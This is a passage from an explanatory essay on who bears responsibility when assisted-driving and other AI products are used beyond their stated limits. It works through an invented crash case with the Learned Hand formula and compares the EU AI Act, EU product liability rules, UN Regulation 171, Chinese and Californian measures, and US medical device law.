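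False alarms from a run-time monitor are harder to deal with, as the aviation results show. Drivers would soon find it unbearable if the monitor handed back control every time it was unsure, and a sudden handover can itself be dangerous. The response can instead depend on how strong the evidence is that the car has left known conditions. For a slight departure, the car might leave a longer gap and require the driver's hands on the wheel. For a larger one, it could slow down gradually. Only a clear departure would end assisted driving, with plenty of notice.

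Logging false activations would also help NHTSA, which has asked for such data while it considers delaying the federal braking standard. Carmakers with good telematics are best placed to provide that data.

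## Who is answerable when a product is used beyond its limits

In the United States, most of these limits and checks are voluntary, so a company can sell a feature without them. After a crash, the driver can blame the maker for allowing the use, and the maker can blame the driver for ignoring the manual.

An invented case helps compare the arguments. A carmaker sells hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but its evidence that the car will brake for stopped vehicles is good only up to 50 mph. The manual tells drivers to watch the road at all times but does not give the 50 mph figure. One night, a driver using the feature at 75 mph looks down at the navigation screen, and the car kills the driver of a broken-down van.

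### The case for blaming the driver

Makers tend to argue that users who knew the rules and broke them should answer for the result. Tesla told the NTSB that the driver decides where it is acceptable to use Autopilot, and OpenAI relied partly on its terms of service in the Raine case. David Gray Widder, who studies ethics in software engineering, found a similar attitude among open-source programmers. Widder writes in Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* that they see themselves as providing a neutral tool and leave the ethics to users they often do not know.

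This argument has some force, because in the example only the driver could have looked through the windscreen and braked. Drivers who expected the maker to pay for every crash might also take less care.

*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) gives two conditions for holding people responsible. It should be fair, meaning that they knew what they were doing and were free to act on their responsibility, and it should be effective, meaning that it encourages the behaviour one wants. It is fair to blame the driver for looking down, because the driver knew the rule and could have followed it, but not for going faster than the automatic braking could handle, because the manual didn't give that speed. Blame is also unlikely to be very effective, since people are poor at supervising automation however often makers tell them to do it.

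A better manual would strengthen the carmaker's case against its own customer, but not against the family of the van driver, who had accepted no risk.

### The case for blaming the maker

Safety investigators tend to hold that anyone who can foresee a misuse and easily prevent it should do so. The NTSB took this view in 2017 when it asked six carmakers to block use outside the intended conditions, and NHTSA came close to it in its Autopilot investigation. In the same Stack Overflow article, Widder argues that engineers can design products to make harmful uses less likely, even if a determined user can get around the restrictions. Widder also cites research that found that business decisions never get the same scrutiny as design decisions under companies' AI principles. The 80 mph maximum in the example is partly a business decision, so a review of the software alone could miss it.

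The American judge Learned Hand put a version of this idea into a formula in 1947. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the carmaker has 100,000 of these cars on the road and each death counts as a loss of $10 million. These figures and the costs below are invented.

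| Precaution | Cost per year | Deaths it must prevent per year to be worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better driver monitoring, at $20 per car | $2 million | 0.2 |
| A 50 mph cap, if each owner values faster hands-free driving at $300 | $30 million | 3 |

Better monitoring is worth its cost if it prevents one death in five years, so the carmaker has little excuse for leaving it out. The cap costs almost nothing to program, but it takes away something owners value, so it is justified under the formula only if it prevents more than three deaths a year. Nobody can tell whether it would without knowing how often these cars meet stopped vehicles at high speed. The carmaker is in the best position to find out, and it should not benefit from failing to collect the data.

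The formula also weighs the owners' comfort against the van driver's life as if the same people received the benefit and bore the risk.

### The case for sharing responsibility

Douglas and colleagues ask who makes decisions about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. People who are exposed without having a say depend on those who decide, and those who decide are responsible for the risks they impose. The table applies this to the example and adds a rental company.

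| Party | Decides about | Benefits from | Exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Maximum speed, driver monitoring, braking threshold | Sales and subscriptions | Lawsuits and loss of reputation |
| Rental company | Which cars and features to offer, and what to tell customers | Rental income | Lawsuits and repair costs |
| Driver | Speed on the day, and where to look | Comfort | Injury, and legal penalties |
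| Van driver | Nothing about the feature | Nothing | Injury or death |

On this view, people and companies are more responsible the more knowledge, control and benefit they have. The carmaker has the most of all three before the journey begins, but the driver has the most control in the last few seconds before a crash.

Douglas and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of responsibility: an *obligation* to prevent something, *accountability* for explaining it, *blameworthiness*, and *liability* to compensate the people affected. Blaming the driver more therefore does not mean blaming the carmaker less. The driver is to blame for looking down, and the carmaker still has to explain why it allowed 80 mph. Only the shares of compensation have to add up to 100%, as when the jury in the Benavides case assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla.

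When several parties share responsibility, each may leave a precaution to the others. A rental company could assume that the carmaker had tested the car at 80 mph, while the carmaker assumed that renters would be careful. One remedy is to assign each task to a single party. Here, the carmaker should have to show that 80 mph is acceptable, because nobody else can measure how far ahead the car recognises a stopped vehicle.

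*Same AI + Different Deployment Plans = Different Ethics* (2024), from Kennesaw State University, argues that a driverless car that could be sold responsibly with a 50 mph cap may be irresponsible to sell without one, even if the rest of its software is identical. At 15 mph, a car that can't interpret its surroundings can safely brake hard, but in heavy traffic at 65 mph the same response could cause a serious crash. The article also describes a driverless tractor that has spinning blades but works slowly in an otherwise empty field. When it can't interpret something, it stops and sends the farmer a picture. The article recommends assessing each deployment separately and regularly reviewing old ones, since an 80 mph limit that is wrong today could become acceptable with better sensors.

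Shared responsibility fits the example best because it explains why both the driver and the carmaker did wrong. It needs the argument about cheap prevention to identify what the carmaker should have done.

### Whether strict limits would cost lives

A carmaker could object that strict limits would withhold features that save lives. Emergency braking roughly halves crashes into the vehicle ahead and can make the rest less severe, so requiring it to be off wherever its maker lacked proof would probably kill people.

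This is a good reason to treat safety features and conveniences differently. The maker should leave emergency braking on above the highest speed at which it is proven to work, provided false braking stays rare, and tell drivers not to rely on it there. Capping the speed of hands-free driving mainly makes driving less comfortable. If a maker believes its system saves lives at 80 mph, for example by keeping drowsy drivers in their lane, it could publish crash rates on the same roads with the system on and off.

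The objection is stronger when a limit is hard to enforce accurately. A 50 mph cap doesn't affect a feature at 45 mph. But a run-time monitor like the one researchers tested on aircraft systems can reject many acceptable conditions, so a life-saving feature could lose much of its benefit if such a monitor controlled when it ran. A chatbot that refused every conversation about suicide would turn away people whom a careful answer might have helped.

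### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on both developers, which it calls *providers*, and deployers. The articles cited below follow *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Most of the duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as AI used in recruitment or as a safety component of certain products.

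In the act, an AI system's *intended purpose* includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. This is close to a legal definition of the operating envelope. Because sales material counts, a company can't easily advertise a product for one use and then claim in the manual that it was for another. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* means much the same in the act as foreseeable misuse does for cars.

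| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them |
| 13 | Provider | State the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and any circumstances that may make it dangerous |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it presents a risk |
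| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime |

Article 9 also sets an order of priority much like the one safety engineers use. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control those that remain, and provide information and training. A provider that could have built in a limit would therefore find it hard to justify relying on a warning instead.

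Deployers can also take on the provider's duties. If an employer turned a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer would then have to share what it knew about the system's limitations, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An ordinary driver has none of these duties, because the act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal purposes.

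None of the duties in Articles 9, 13 and 26 applied on 6 December 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties had been due to begin. Article 72 was not postponed, but it has little practical effect yet because it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them were postponed.

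Even after those dates, many older products will be exempt. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply.

The act largely excludes cars, which it leaves to vehicle law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU expect that law to include matching requirements "in due course", but give no date for cars.

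### The EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability law determines who pays for harm, whereas the AI Act is meant to prevent it. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the EU's new Product Liability Directive holds makers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly covers AI and other software. The van driver's family would have to show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the carmaker was careless.

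Both the new directive and the one it replaces require courts to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product when deciding whether it is defective. A carmaker could not defeat a claim just by pointing to an instruction it knew many drivers ignored. It could still argue that needing an attentive driver does not make a car defective.

The 1985 rules still applied on 6 December 2026, and member states had until 9 December to put the new directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the new directive, as corrected, covers products sold or put into service after 8 December. Older products normally stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A carmaker that used a software update in 2027 to raise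 the maximum hands-free speed of older cars could therefore become liable under the new directive.

### UN Regulation 171

The vehicle rules that most directly address the 80 mph example are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) oversees the regulation, which took effect on 22 September 2024. In countries that apply it, which do not include the United States, a carmaker needs approval from a public authority for each type of vehicle.

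Under the regulation, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". Makers must also take "effective measures to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver", so the driver's responsibility does not excuse the maker. The table compares the regulation's original text with the Mach-E in the two fatal crashes. The UN circulated formal notice of amendments in 2025 (United Nations, 2025), so some details may have changed.

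| Topic | UN Regulation 171 | Mach-E |
|---|---|---|
| Information for drivers | Must cover the system's limits and what the car does beyond them | Manual did not mention the cut-off for stationary vehicles |
| Lower speed limit ahead | Car slows to the new limit, though the maker may let the driver reject the change | Only with an optional assistant |
| Preset margin above the speed limit | Not allowed | Up to 20 mph |
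| Driver looks away | Warning within 5 seconds | Warning after 5 seconds |
| Shortest look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds or more, depending on the situation | 0.2 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Maker must have a strategy for them | Not added up |
| Hands off the wheel | Warning within 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | Allowed on approved highways |

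The time limits for driver monitoring are close to Ford's. If a driver keeps looking away, the car must give a stronger warning after three more seconds and begin to stop itself no more than 10 seconds after that. The total is up to 18 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h (81 mph) travels about 650 metres. Before countries voted on the rules, the European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) argued for a shorter time limit for distraction. The rule on repeated glances might have caught the pattern in San Antonio, but it lets the maker choose the strategy.

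The original text does not allow sustained hands-free driving, but regulators have been considering whether to relax that restriction. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to let cars go without asking drivers to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. A UN working party had already submitted another set of changes for a vote due in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring in that draft but worried that more hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to full automation.

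The regulation is stricter about limits than about attention. A maker must tell the approval authority what the system's limits are and which of them the car can detect. When the car detects that it has crossed a limit, it must notify the driver and end its assistance in a controllable way. If the car cannot detect a limit, the maker must explain why that does not make the system unsafe. The carmaker in the example would have to explain how a car at 80 mph stays safe when it may not recognise a stopped van.

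Makers must also notify the authority of serious crashes as soon as practical, but as in the United States, they only have to report crashes they know about. At least once a year, they must report on how the system performs, including the distance driven with it active, how often it switched off because it had exceeded a boundary, and the share of distance driven with a set speed above the speed limit. NHTSA chose not to collect these mileage figures routinely.

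### China's rules and California's case against Tesla

Less than three weeks after the fatal Xiaomi crash in 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers to state clearly what their Level 2 systems, known in China as "combined driver assistance", can and can't do, and not to exaggerate their abilities in advertising. In September 2025, it published a draft mandatory safety standard for these systems, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft covers driver monitoring and the data that cars must record.

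In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, published on 16 December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that Tesla had broken the law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its advertising. From May 2021, Tesla had also described the system as designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) instead put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla complied, and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that there would be no suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue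 to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla went further in January and stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. According to Electrek, the change also steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, which costs $99 a month.

The case probably did some good, since Teoh's survey had found that the name "Autopilot" made people more likely to think risky behaviour was safe. But the change came nearly five years after the advertising began, and it concerned what Tesla called the system, not which roads it would run on or how fast.

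### US law on medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device states its intended use, and the FDA reviews many devices for that use before they go on sale. A maker needs a new clearance to make a major change to a cleared device's intended use. Doctors have more freedom, because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not restrict how they use a legally marketed device to treat their own patients. This helps explain why the FDA responded to the possible misuse of stroke software with a letter to hospitals instead of a ban.

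There are good reasons for that freedom. A patient with a rare condition may need a treatment that no maker has tested for it, and a doctor can weigh the risk for that patient. Those reasons are weaker for stroke software if staff treat a missing flag as a diagnosis without realising that they have gone beyond the intended use.

When a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the hospital must report it to the device's maker, and it must also report deaths to the FDA. This applies to harm from user error as well as faulty equipment. Hospitals do not have to count how often staff use software for the wrong purpose without hurting anyone, so this misuse could become more common without being noticed until someone was injured.

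The EU will place more of the duty on hospitals. From August 2028, a hospital that uses stroke software classed as high-risk will have to follow its instructions, monitor its operation and suspend its use if it presents a risk.

### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Must the maker state limits? | Must anyone prevent misuse? | Must anyone monitor real use? | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
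| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, through design first | Yes, both provider and deployer | Main duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU product liability | Not directly, though poor warnings can count against the maker | Not directly, but the maker pays if a defect causes harm | No | 1985 rules apply; new directive due on 9 December |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with yearly reports | In force |
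| China, driver assistance | Yes | Draft standard includes driver monitoring | Draft standard includes data recording | Ministry's 2025 instructions issued; standard planned for 2027 |
| California, Tesla case | No, but advertising must not mislead | No | No | Case closed |
| US medical devices | Yes | Mostly left to doctors | Partly, through reports of harm | In force |

UN Regulation 171 is the only rule already in force for which the answer to all three questions is yes, and it does not apply in the United States. There, NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The new braking standard, FMVSS 127, will set a minimum for emergency braking but will not limit how fast a car may drive hands-free. The van driver's family would mainly have to rely on a lawsuit after the death.

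The regulation's protection also depends on how closely the authority examines the maker's account of its system. The regulation's main text sets no maximum speed for hands-on assistance in a car that cannot recognise a stationary vehicle. An authority could therefore approve such a system if it accepted the maker's argument that an attentive driver would make up for this gap.
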